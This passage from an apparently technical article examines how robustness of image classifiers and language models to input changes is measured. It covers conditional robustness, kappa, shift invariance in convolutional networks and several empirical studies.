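The newer network, ResNet-50, also did better than AlexNet on a second test in the same paper. Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of more than 30 slightly changed pictures, such as a photograph sliding sideways one pixel at a time, and counted how often a network's top label changed. They compared each picture with the one before it, except in sequences of random noise, where they compared it with the clean photograph. AlexNet changed its label on 11.0% of the one-pixel steps and ResNet-50 on about 4.8%, or 44% as often. Averaged over ten kinds of change, ResNet-50's rate was 58% of AlexNet's.

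The claim that robustness had barely changed also applies only to the networks up to ResNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the larger ResNeXt-101 too, and its relative corruption error was 80.1%.

### The video experiment

Gu and colleagues used CR and found that more accurate classifiers were more robust to several kinds of change. They took their pictures from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of 380,000 short segments from 210,000 videos, each segment showing an object in an ordinary setting. The classifiers had to sort the 56,209 anchor frames into 23 classes. They split the frames by video into training, validation and test sets.

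The comparison covers 24 models, produced by training 12 network architectures in two ways. The models trained from scratch reached accuracies of 72.5% to 80.4%, and those that started from networks already trained on ImageNet reached 83.9% to 88.7%. For all 24 models, the only changes made to the training images were random cropping and resizing, because training on a distortion makes a network unusually good at handling it.

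The researchers compared each anchor frame with its ten neighbours. They also applied ten artificial distortions to each anchor frame, each at five strengths, and averaged CR over the strengths. They made the shifts by moving the area cropped from the frame, which avoided blank edges.

CR rose strongly with accuracy for neighbouring frames, for shifts and for changes in saturation, hue and brightness. It showed no clear relation to accuracy for the noisier distortions. The researchers then calculated, across the 24 models, how closely CR under one kind of change tracked CR under another:

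| Kind of change | Correlation with video frames | Correlation with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Hue | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 1 |
| Shot noise | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.26 |

When no suitable video exists, Gu and colleagues recommend using shifts and colour changes instead. A model's conditional robustness under pixelation does not indicate how it handles neighbouring frames.

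The result for shifts contradicted Azulay and Weiss, who had found modern networks less stable under shifts than older ones. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to Azulay and Weiss's test, which placed a smaller picture inside a larger frame, a large change from the full-sized pictures the networks were trained on. The two groups also used different measures, since Azulay and Weiss counted every change in the top label.

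### What the correlation establishes

For neighbouring frames, a and b are nearly equal, so if a model's results on the two frames were independent, its CR would equal its accuracy. Across the 24 models, CR would then range from 72.5% for the least accurate to 88.7% for the most accurate. It would correlate perfectly with accuracy, even though success on one frame would not make success on the next more likely for any model.

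Real results on neighbouring frames are far from independent, but the same problem remains. Suppose that for every model, 80% of frames give the same result as their neighbour, right or wrong, and the model's success on the other 20% is a fresh draw with probability a. Then

CR = 0.8 + 0.2a

which is 94.5% for the least accurate model and 97.7% for the most accurate. All the models are equally stable in this example, and CR still rises with accuracy. A positive correlation is therefore not enough to show that more accurate networks are closer to invariant.

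Every model pretrained on ImageNet was more accurate than every model trained from scratch, so pretraining may explain part of the correlation across all 24 models. Similarly, accuracy may explain part of the high correlations between kinds of change, because two kinds of CR that both rise with accuracy will also rise together.

In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues tried six training techniques, with 25 settings for each, and kept every model within 1.2% of its original accuracy. No technique improved CR on video frames for all 12 architectures. The gains they report for particular architectures were small, between 0.8% and 1.3%. This suggests that raising CR without raising accuracy was difficult, at least with the methods of 2019.

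A higher CR can still be useful to someone who relies on a classifier's correct answers. The problem arises only when someone uses CR as evidence that one network responds less to irrelevant changes than another.

### Comparing like with like

#### Items that both models got right

The simplest way to remove the selection effect is to calculate both CRs on the questions that both models originally answered correctly. Suppose the weaker model's 20 hard questions are among the stronger model's 300, and the stronger model keeps 14 of them. On the 520 shared questions, the stronger model then keeps 494 correct answers (95.0%), compared with 92.7% for the weaker model. The stronger model now has the higher CR overall, as it does on each kind of question.

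The shared set leaves out the other 280 hard questions, where most of the stronger model's losses occur, so 95.0% is a poor guide to how that model will perform in use. The set also depends on which models are compared. Adding a third, weaker model could shrink it and change every model's score.

If the models' answers vary randomly between runs, testers again need separate runs for selecting questions and for measuring losses, because the weaker model's correct answers will usually include more lucky ones.

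#### Matching by difficulty

Testers can also sort the questions by difficulty and compare the models within each group. To get a single score, they can average the group scores using the same weights for every model. With equal weights for easy and hard questions, the weaker model scores 77% and the stronger 83%. The difficulty ratings should come from an independent source, such as people or a separate set of models, because lucky answers from the compared models would otherwise affect how the questions are sorted.

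Grouping questions by difficulty makes the estimates less precise. The weaker model has only 20 right answers on hard questions, so the Wilson interval for its 60% runs from 39% to 78%. That range includes the stronger model's 70%, so this test wouldn't establish which model is more stable on hard questions. Questions within a group can also differ in difficulty, so some of the selection effect may remain.

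#### Reporting the recovery rate

Reporting the recovery rate beside CR shows how much a model's result on the changed input depends on its original result. In the toy case, the two rates are 90% and 30%, a difference of 60 points. If the original and changed results were independent, the difference would be zero whatever the model's accuracy.

The recovery rate is hard to estimate precisely for very accurate models because they give few wrong answers. A model with 98% accuracy on 1,000 items gives only 20 wrong answers. Also, when one model has the higher CR and the other has the higher recovery rate, the two measures don't give a ranking.

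#### Correcting for chance agreement

Cohen's kappa, described earlier as a measure of agreement between raters, can combine the four counts into one number. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used it to test whether two observers, such as a person and a neural network, make mistakes on the same pictures, and called the result error consistency. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50's kappa averaged 0.068 with people but was 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system.

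A tester can treat the same model before and after a transformation as the two observers. The observed agreement is the share of items with the same result both times:

observed agreement = (R + W) / N

The expected agreement is what independent results with the same accuracies would give:

expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

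kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For the toy classifier, the observed agreement is 0.86 and the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.668. Kappa is therefore 0.192 / 0.332 = 0.58. In the invented video example, where 80% of results carried over and the rest were fresh draws, every model would have a kappa of 0.8, even though their CRs differ. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses kappa in a similar way to compare a language model with its compressed versions.

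Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't remove the selection effect. Suppose that in the reversal example the weaker model recovers 24 of its 480 wrong answers and the stronger recovers 60 of its 200. Kappa is then 0.88 for the weaker model and 0.51 for the stronger, an even more misleading ranking than CR's. The weaker model fails almost all the hard questions both times, and kappa counts these repeated failures as agreement. Likewise, a classifier that always answers "cat" has a kappa of 1 under any label-preserving transformation.

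Kappa is also unreliable near perfect accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues note that it becomes unstable when the expected agreement is high, and that it still depends on accuracy despite correcting for it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that a difference between the two accuracies limits how high kappa can be. Kappa is undefined if both accuracies are perfect and zero if only one is. A model that is right on all 1,000 originals and on 990 of the transformed versions therefore has a CR of 99% and a kappa of zero.

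### Recent language models

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 examine whether more capable language models are also more robust, and their findings differ. None of them reports conditional robustness.

#### Stability that follows task performance

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness largely comes with being good at a task. They tested nine open-weight models (whose trained parameters are public) on six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether a film review is positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Each model answered 100 questions per dataset under 24 configurations, which combined paraphrases, different numbers of worked examples, random characters and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same output all 24 times.

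Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in the robustness score. On the film reviews, accuracy ranged from 95% to 97% and the robustness score from 81% to 94%. The researchers compare these scores with a baseline in which a model has the same independent chance of success in every configuration. With 97% accuracy, such a model would be right in all 24 configurations on only 48% of questions, so the real models did much better.

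A model can beat that baseline just because some questions are easier than others. For example, a model might always be right on 94% of the reviews and guess at random between "positive" and "negative" each time it is asked about the rest. Its accuracy would be 97% and its robustness score 94%, and neither figure would change if all 24 configurations had identical wording. Comparing a score with the baseline therefore can't separate the effect of rewording from the effect of asking again.

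The correlation also reflects differences between tasks more than differences between models. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on the hardest dataset to 97% on the easiest, while models often had similar accuracy within a dataset. Models with similar accuracy could still differ greatly in stability. On a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a percentage point in accuracy, but the larger model gave the same answer every time on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge this case but regard such differences as secondary to the overall trend.

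They also cite results from ToRR, a set of tests about reading tables, one of which shows that a model can look robust by failing consistently. On questions about financial tables, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an accuracy of 4% and the highest robustness score of the 14 models, 0.63. ToRR's score is high when a model's marks on a question barely vary, as happens when they are nearly always zero.

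The researchers suggest that measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis, since robustness should improve as models master each task. The evidence supports the claim that answers on easy tasks are more stable. It gives less reason to stop measuring robustness, because the two gpt-oss models differed by 22 points in robustness despite nearly equal accuracy.

#### Consistency without matching accuracy

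*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models on two multiple-choice datasets and a set of mathematics problems, varying the prompt, the order of the options and the random seed. Its main measure is also abbreviated CR, but this stands for consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match, whether right or wrong.

More accurate models were generally more consistent, but there were clear exceptions. When the prompt varied on MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 70B's average accuracy was 6.6 points higher than Llama-3 70B's, but its consistency rate was slightly lower (70.8% versus 72%). Mistral Large has 75% more parameters than Llama-3.1 70B, but both had an overall consistency rate of 74% on that dataset. Nalbandyan and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't reliably predict robustness.

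The overall correlation between accuracy and consistency arises partly because two right answers always match, while two wrong ones can differ. On a ten-option test, if a model's answers to two versions of a question were independent and its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, its consistency rate would be 28% at 50% accuracy and 64% at 80% accuracy.

The study's most striking exception is Qwen-2 7B, the smallest model. Despite its low accuracy, it was the most consistent model on both multiple-choice datasets (95.8% and 92.5%) when only the random seed changed. These figures show that it tended to repeat its answers to an unchanged question, but not whether it coped well with rewording.

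#### Larger models that lose more points

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* that larger models can be less robust. They tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD (questions whose answers appear in a passage) and AMEGA (written answers to clinical questions). They used a language model to rewrite every item in two ways, by replacing words with synonyms and by changing sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

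On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and rearrangement lowered it by 1.6. Larger models tended to lose more points to synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the drop. On the other two tests, SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose fewer points, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the task.

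The MMLU correlation has a simpler explanation, at least in part. Two of the models had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. The smallest scored 13.3%, below the 25% that guessing would give, and another scored 25.7%. AMEGA requires written answers, so lucky guesses are rare, and on that test the smallest model lost the most, 4.0 of its 15.7 points.

The last column below divides each MMLU drop by the model's original accuracy above 25%, which changes how the models compare. This assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer and that synonyms don't affect how often those guesses are right.

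| Model | Original accuracy | Drop in points | Drop as share of accuracy | Drop as share of accuracy above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 11.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 12.2% | 18.8% |
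| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 12.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 14.7% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 10.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 11.0% | 15.5% |

In the last column, the largest Llama and Qwen models lost a smaller share than the smaller ones, and the Gemma models all lost about the same share. These figures don't support the conclusion that larger models are more fragile on MMLU.

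Some of the drop may also come from invalid pairs. The researchers told the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but in one printed example it changed the answer option "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Such changes would penalise knowledgeable models most, because a model that relied on the theory's name could lose its right answer, while one that had been guessing would be unaffected.

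The models' accuracy ranking hardly changed on MMLU. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98 with synonyms and 0.99 with rearranged sentences. It was between 0.87 and 0.93 on the other two tests. In a separate test of six open-weight models, Romanou and colleagues found much lower rank correlations, between 0.63 and 0.67, after padding the prompts with quotation marks and line breaks. Models that all lose about a tenth of their accuracy stay in the same order, so a stable ranking doesn't mean that their answers are stable.

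*LANTERN* (2026) also finds no clear link between a model's size and its robustness to typing errors and other changes in the questions. Like the MMLU result, this finding is based on changes in total accuracy, in which gains can offset losses. Kostić and colleagues ran McNemar's test on each model, which requires the numbers of lost and gained answers. Publishing those numbers would let readers calculate every model's loss rate and recovery rate. With the item-by-item results, readers could also compare a small and a large model on the questions that both originally got right.

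## What the measures reveal about invariance

Invariance concerns a model's output on every input, but conditional robustness (CR) covers only the inputs the model originally got right, so CR measures only part of invariance.

### Retained answers are unchanged answers

Suppose that x and T(x) have the same right answer y, that only one output counts as y, and that the model gets x right, so f(x) = y.

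- If the output stays the same, then f(T(x)) = f(x) = y, and the model has retained its right answer.
- If the model retains its right answer, then f(T(x)) = y = f(x), and the output has stayed the same.

Among originally correct inputs, "retained" and "unchanged" therefore describe exactly the same cases, and

CR = P(f(T(x)) = f(x) | f(x) = y)

The right-hand side is the model's consistency on the inputs it originally got right. Total consistency also includes the inputs it got wrong:

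consistency = a × CR + (1 − a) × consistency on wrong answers

In the toy case, the classifier kept the same label for the 720 images in R and changed its label for the 140 in L and G. It got the other 140 images wrong both times. If it gave 90 of them the same wrong label both times, total consistency is (720 + 90) / 1,000 = 81%. Consistency on the 200 originally wrong images is 90 / 200 = 45%, half the CR of 90%.

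If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single correct answer that becomes wrong when the input changes proves that the model isn't invariant to that change. A CR of 100% doesn't prove invariance, because the model's wrong answers may still have changed.

The French typing experiment shows how much this matters in practice. Yu and colleagues published the share of questions on which each model changed its answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another, and the share that went from right to wrong. Combining these with the original accuracies gives the following results for the heavier edits:

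| Model | CR | Consistency on wrong answers | Total consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.4% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.6% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.1% | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91.5% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.4% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.6% | 87.4% | 94.6% |

Wrong answers changed about two to four times as often as right ones, so CR overstates how stable the models' outputs were. The gap was only one to three points because most of their answers were right. For a model with 30% accuracy, it could be much larger.

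### One-pixel shifts

Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture. Many researchers assumed that this design made them invariant to small shifts. Azulay and Weiss tested the assumption on six trained networks, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and four ways of making a one-pixel change:

- Cut a random square from the photograph, enlarge or shrink it to the size the network expects, then move the square by one pixel diagonally and repeat.
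- Shrink the photograph, place it in a larger black frame, and move it by one pixel.
- Do the same, but fill the frame with colours that blend into the photograph.
- Keep the small photograph where it is in the black frame, and make it one pixel larger.

The researchers applied a fixed change to each picture instead of searching for one that would fool the network. The table shows how often the top label changed for five of the networks. Keras and PyTorch are software libraries that supply trained networks.

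| Network | Cropped photograph | Small photograph in a black frame |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

To check whether these were all near ties between two labels, Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top label changed. It changed by an average of 9.3 percentage points for the Keras version of ResNet50 in the black frame.

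These change rates are the complement of total consistency, so they don't determine CR. A network that changed only wrong labels could have a change rate of 29% and a CR of 100%. The change rates do show that none of the networks was invariant. They are weaker evidence that newer networks are less stable than older ones, because ResNet50 was much less stable than the older VGG16 in the Keras versions but almost level with it in the PyTorch versions.

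### Why stride breaks translation invariance

The argument that convolutional networks should ignore shifts runs as follows:

1. A convolutional layer applies a detector at every position and records the responses in a map. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the map moves one pixel to the right.
2. Many networks end by adding up, or averaging, the responses in each map. Moving a map doesn't change its sum, so the final label shouldn't change either.

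Azulay and Weiss prove that this is correct if the network keeps every response. But most networks save computation by using a stride. With a stride of two, for example, a layer calculates only every second response in each direction. Suppose a detector responds only when a dog's nose is exactly at its centre. The sum of its responses is then 1 if the nose is on an even-numbered pixel and 0 if it is on an odd-numbered one, so moving the dog by one pixel changes what the final layer receives.

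Strides multiply from layer to layer. In InceptionResNetV2, the sixth network in the experiment, the combined stride is 60. The argument therefore guarantees the same sum only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 60 pixels, which is true of one shift in 3,600.

A stride does no harm if the skipped responses can be worked out from the ones that remain. Azulay and Weiss call such a map "shiftable". Let r(x) be the response at position x, let xᵢ be the positions that the layer keeps, and let B be a fixed function for filling in the gaps:

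r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) × r(xᵢ)

Adding up both sides over every position x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K × Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is the sum of B(x − xᵢ) over all x, which is the same for every kept position. The left side doesn't change when the picture moves, so the sum of the kept responses can't change either.

For a map to be shiftable, the layer must keep at least two responses for each cycle of the map's finest ripple. This condition comes from the sampling theorem in signal processing. A detector that responds at only one pixel produces ripples too fine for a stride of two, but one that responds gradually over several pixels may not.

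Blurring a map before skipping responses removes the fine ripples, but networks also contain nonlinear steps that can bring them back. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single row of numbers:

| Step | Original | Shifted by one | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
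| Set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 and 6 |

The blur keeps the two sums equal when the layer skips values, but the threshold in the last row then makes them differ. Results from full networks fit this account. Networks with added blurring still changed their label about 15% of the time when a small photograph moved by one pixel in its frame. Azulay and Weiss also trained separate classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. The classifiers that used early layers changed their label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

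### Full and partial invariance

The architecture doesn't guarantee invariance, but a network might still learn it. Training usually includes randomly cropped versions of each photograph, so the same object appears in slightly different positions. Azulay and Weiss distinguish two possible results. A fully invariant classifier gives the same output for any picture and its shifted version, while a partially invariant one does so only for pictures similar to those in its training set.

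Their evidence points to partial invariance. They rated how typical each photograph was by its similarity to the ten closest training images, using ResNet50's internal features to measure similarity whichever network they were testing. A one-pixel shift of the crop almost never changed the label for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Typical ImageNet photographs have a strong bias in composition. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in close-up with the face in the centre. A network can therefore do very well in training without learning to handle a small terrier in a corner.

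The distinction between partial and full invariance helps explain why Gu and colleagues disagreed with Azulay and Weiss about shifts. Gu and colleagues tested partial invariance by shifting crops of ordinary video frames, whereas Azulay and Weiss's small photograph in a black frame is closer to a test of full invariance. Gu and colleagues point out that Azulay and Weiss's own networks became more stable as the photograph grew towards its normal size. In the newer networks, the label changed about 30% of the time at around 100 pixels and about 10% at around 220 pixels. A network could therefore do better than its predecessors on ordinary pictures but no better on unusual ones.

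Larger shifts show the limits of learned invariance more clearly. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks to recognise small pictures, such as digits or items of clothing, that always appeared at the left edge of a black canvas. They then tested the networks on the same pictures all over the canvas, so only the change in position could cause a failure.

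Every network reached at least 95% accuracy at the left edge. Without earlier training on other pictures, AlexNet and VGG16 scored no better than chance (10%) across the canvas, so their CR for a move to a random position was at most 10/95, or about 11%. Networks first trained to classify ImageNet photographs always did better, so a network can learn to recognise new objects in places where it has never seen them.

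Further training can weaken a network's ability to recognize objects in different positions. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on rendered three-dimensional objects placed all over the canvas, and accuracy reached at least 95%. After more training with the same kind of objects placed only at the left edge, average accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6%. A CR measured before a model's latest round of training may therefore no longer hold.

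### The same label from a different representation

A network turns its input into a series of internal representations, which are lists of numbers that later layers use to choose a label. The label can stay the same even when these numbers change a lot. Suppose a classifier scores an image 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and blurring the image changes the scores to 3.1 and 3.0. The label is still "cat", so the answer counts as retained under CR, although one more small change could overturn it. A very small change in the scores can also lose a correct answer, as when 3.1 and 3.0 become 3.0 and 3.1.

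A model can keep more of its correct answers than another model even when its probabilities move more. The differences in the French experiment were small, but Qwen3-32B had a higher CR than Qwen3-14B under the heavier edits (97.1% against 96.6%), while the average probability it gave to the right answer fell further (1.5 percentage points against 1.4).

#### Robustness without invariant units

Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) asked in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* whether networks that are robust to a transformation are so because their internal representations become invariant to it. A network might instead use some units for ordinary pictures and others for transformed ones.

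One study trained networks to recognise either the faces of 388 people or the 1,000 ImageNet categories. In each experiment, some categories appeared in training both with and without a transformation such as blur, and the others appeared only without it. A network that had learned an invariant representation should also recognise blurred pictures from categories it had never seen blurred.

To measure invariance inside the network, they compared the activity of each unit before and after the transformation. If a unit's activity is u for the original picture and v for the transformed one, its score is

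1 − |v − u| / (v + u)

A unit whose activation falls from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 1 − 0.2 / 1.4 = 0.86, and one that falls from 0.8 to zero scores zero. The researchers averaged the score only over pictures that activated the unit, because a unit that never responds is stable but useless. About 10% to 20% of units were active for any one picture. Switching off the others lowered accuracy by less than one point overall.

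When only a few categories appeared in transformed form in training, the networks recognised transformed pictures from those categories almost perfectly, yet the units showed almost no invariance. This was because the transformation itself indicated the category. If only one person's photographs are blurred in training, for example, a blurred photograph is almost certainly of that person. The networks' errors confirmed this explanation, since transformed pictures from other categories were mostly misclassified as members of those few. CR calculated on the few categories alone would have been close to 100%, because the networks got almost none of their transformed pictures wrong.

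As more categories appeared transformed, the units became more invariant and accuracy rose on categories the network had never seen transformed. The trend was strong for blur and filtering but weak for rotation, where accuracy on the never-transformed categories rose only a few points. Zaidi and colleagues conclude that invariance drives robustness when many categories appear transformed. The pattern fits that explanation, but both quantities rose with the number of transformed categories, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that one caused the other. The finding that robustness can exist without invariance is more secure, because a single clear case establishes it.

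#### Embeddings of edited photographs

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* measures movement in the embeddings of six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families. Other programs use these embeddings to classify pictures or estimate depth. The researchers applied nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression, fog and changes in brightness, each at several strengths. One of their scores for an image is

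(1 − smallest cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formula uses the two versions of the image whose embeddings are furthest apart, so a score of zero means every version has the same embedding.

The embeddings often moved substantially, but less in transformer models than in comparable convolutional ones. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Across images, average accuracy on the edited versions fell roughly linearly as the score rose.

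How far an embedding moves when the image changes can help predict when a model will lose correct answers, even before anyone has labelled the images. The prediction holds only on average, because an individual embedding can move far in a direction that doesn't affect the label. Small movement alone doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that gave every image the same embedding would show no movement at all.

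### Why language models lose right answers

#### Narrow margins

Yu and colleagues' models chose among printed options without writing out their reasoning, so each answer has an exact margin between the two leading options. The losses were concentrated in the quarter of right answers with the narrowest margins, which contained 63% to 94% of the losses under the heavier edits, depending on the model.

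Qwen3-32B lost 79 right answers, 74 of them in the quarter with the narrowest margins. About 11% of its narrow-margin right answers became wrong, compared with about 0.25% of the rest. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, lost 22% of its narrow-margin right answers and 4% of the rest, so its wide-margin answers were less stable than Qwen3-32B's.

When the researchers ran a spelling corrector on the heavily edited questions, Qwen3-8B gained 83 right answers but lost 52 others. Typing errors alone probably don't explain the failures, because if they did, correcting them should rarely do harm. More likely, almost any change to the text can change the model's answer when its top choices are nearly tied.

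A misspelt word could also be worse than no word at all. The researchers deleted each edited word and compared the right option's score with that of its strongest rival. Over all questions, the right option did better with the misspelt words present than with them deleted, so the models usually got some use out of them. But on the questions that the two smaller Gemma models had answered correctly until the words were misspelt, the right option did better with those words deleted. Part of this reversal is a selection effect, because these questions were selected for the models' failure on the misspelt version.

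Margins show which answers are at risk, but not why a margin is narrow. The model may have been guessing, or two options may have been close. The experiment also covers only three kinds of typing error, applied one at a time, and models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. A model that reasons at length before answering has no single margin of this kind.

#### Tracing failures inside the model

Han and colleagues examined the internals of three language models to find the source of their failures. They used 677 pairs of mathematics problems, of which 341 swapped the characters' names and 336 changed the numbers. Each model attempted both versions, generating the most probable token at each step. The middle columns below give the share of all pairs that went from right to wrong, so the loss rates among problems the models first got right are at least this high.

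| Model | Names swapped | Numbers rewritten | Answers restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

The researchers first used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. They recorded the first layer at which the two versions of a problem gave different words. In pairs where the model lost its correct answer, the split came about two layers earlier on average than in other pairs, but this difference is a weak guide to individual cases. Even the best predictor they tried, which counts how often the gap between the versions widens from one layer to the next, ranked a pair with a lost answer above a stable pair at most 68% of the time, and chance would be 50%.

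The last column comes from activation patching. The researchers ran the altered problem again, but at one layer they replaced the internal numbers for the altered words with those from the original run. If the model then answered correctly, they could trace the failure to how it had represented those words at that layer. The replacement restored the correct answer for most of the Llama failures they examined and for almost none of the other two models' failures. They call Llama's failures "localized" and suggest that in the other models the damage spreads through many parts of the network.

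Another experiment complicates this account. Switching off one component in a single layer restored the right answer in up to 29 of Qwen's 60 cases, even though this gives the model no information about the original wording. These answers may have been so close to the boundary between right and wrong that many kinds of disturbance could correct them. The researchers also counted a case as restored if the change worked in any one layer, which made chance restorations more likely.

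Attempts to repair the models had little success. The best method, which adds a fixed correction to a model's internal numbers, restored 12.2% of Llama's lost answers, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. The detailed analysis covers only the first 60 failures in each model, and all three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024.

### From lost answers to a lack of understanding

Han and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion. If a model truly understood a mathematics problem, they argue, changing a name or writing "$5" as "5 dollars" wouldn't alter its answer. Written out in full, the argument is:

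1. A model that understands a problem gives the same answer after any change that leaves the meaning alone.
2. These changes left the meaning alone.
3. They caused the model to lose its right answer.
4. Therefore, the model didn't understand the problem.

The meaning plausibly stayed the same in nearly all these pairs, for the reasons given earlier. It is also fairly safe to say that the changes caused the losses. Han and colleagues report no rerun of the unchanged problems, but the noise floors that Rane measured are far too low to account for losses on 29% to 45% of all pairs. Some of the losses could still be formatting errors, because the models had to write the final answer after a special marker, and a correct solution with the answer in the wrong place might have counted as wrong.

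People can understand something and still make mistakes about it. They recognise cars well, for example, but make more mistakes when a car is in an unfamiliar position. In *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation* (2016), 89 people identified cars, ships, motorcycles and animals after a brief glimpse. Changes in position, size and rotation made the task harder to different degrees, and people and neural networks largely agreed on which were hardest.

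Human robustness can also be tied to particular categories, as it was in the networks that Zaidi and colleagues trained. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained people on a few hundred noisy pictures. They recognised objects well through noise from the start, and they improved further on the categories they practised. Before practising, they must have failed on some pictures they could recognise afterwards, but nobody would conclude that they hadn't known what the objects were.

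These experiments tested vision under difficult conditions, whereas a rewording such as "5 dollars" is easy to read. They refute the claim that understanding prevents all such errors, but not the weaker claim that someone who understands a problem will rarely switch from a right answer to a wrong one because of a trivial rewording. To apply the weaker claim, we need to know how often people make that switch on the same pairs, and Han and colleagues did not test people.

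The argument is more convincing as a claim about what the model's answers depend on. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, and it loses a correct answer when only the wording changes, then its original success depended partly on that wording. Because the wording doesn't affect the mathematics, the model wasn't working from the mathematical structure alone. This applies to at least a third of the problems Llama-3-8B originally solved, apart from any losses due to noise or marking. Anyone who took its test score as evidence of general mathematical skill would have good reason to lower their estimate of that skill.

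Whether lost answers show a lack of understanding depends on what understanding means. If it means using only the relevant features of a problem, lost answers are direct evidence against it. If it means having a method that usually works but sometimes fails, a model can understand a problem and still lose the answer. The patching results give some support to the second view for Llama. When the researchers restored its representation of the altered words, the rest of the network usually reached the right answer, which suggests that the model had trouble reading the problem rather than solving it. The evidence isn't decisive, because the restored representation may also have carried over part of the original solution.

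The link with narrow margins is just as open to interpretation. CR is the same whether an answer that the model barely preferred was a guess made without understanding or a sound judgement held with little confidence.

### From high CR to invariance

A high CR doesn't establish that a model is invariant, even under the transformation tested. Invariance must hold for every input, so a classifier that is invariant under a one-pixel shift to the right is also invariant under a 50-pixel shift, which is 50 one-pixel shifts in a row. A CR of 99% for the one-pixel shift doesn't guarantee similar robustness to the 50-pixel shift. If each one-pixel shift lost 1% of the remaining correct answers, and none came back, only 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5% would survive all 50.

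The result also doesn't carry over to other transformations, so a model that keeps every right answer under blur may lose most of them under rotation. Zaidi and colleagues found that networks trained on one transformation coped well with it but, apart from changes in colour, generally not with others.

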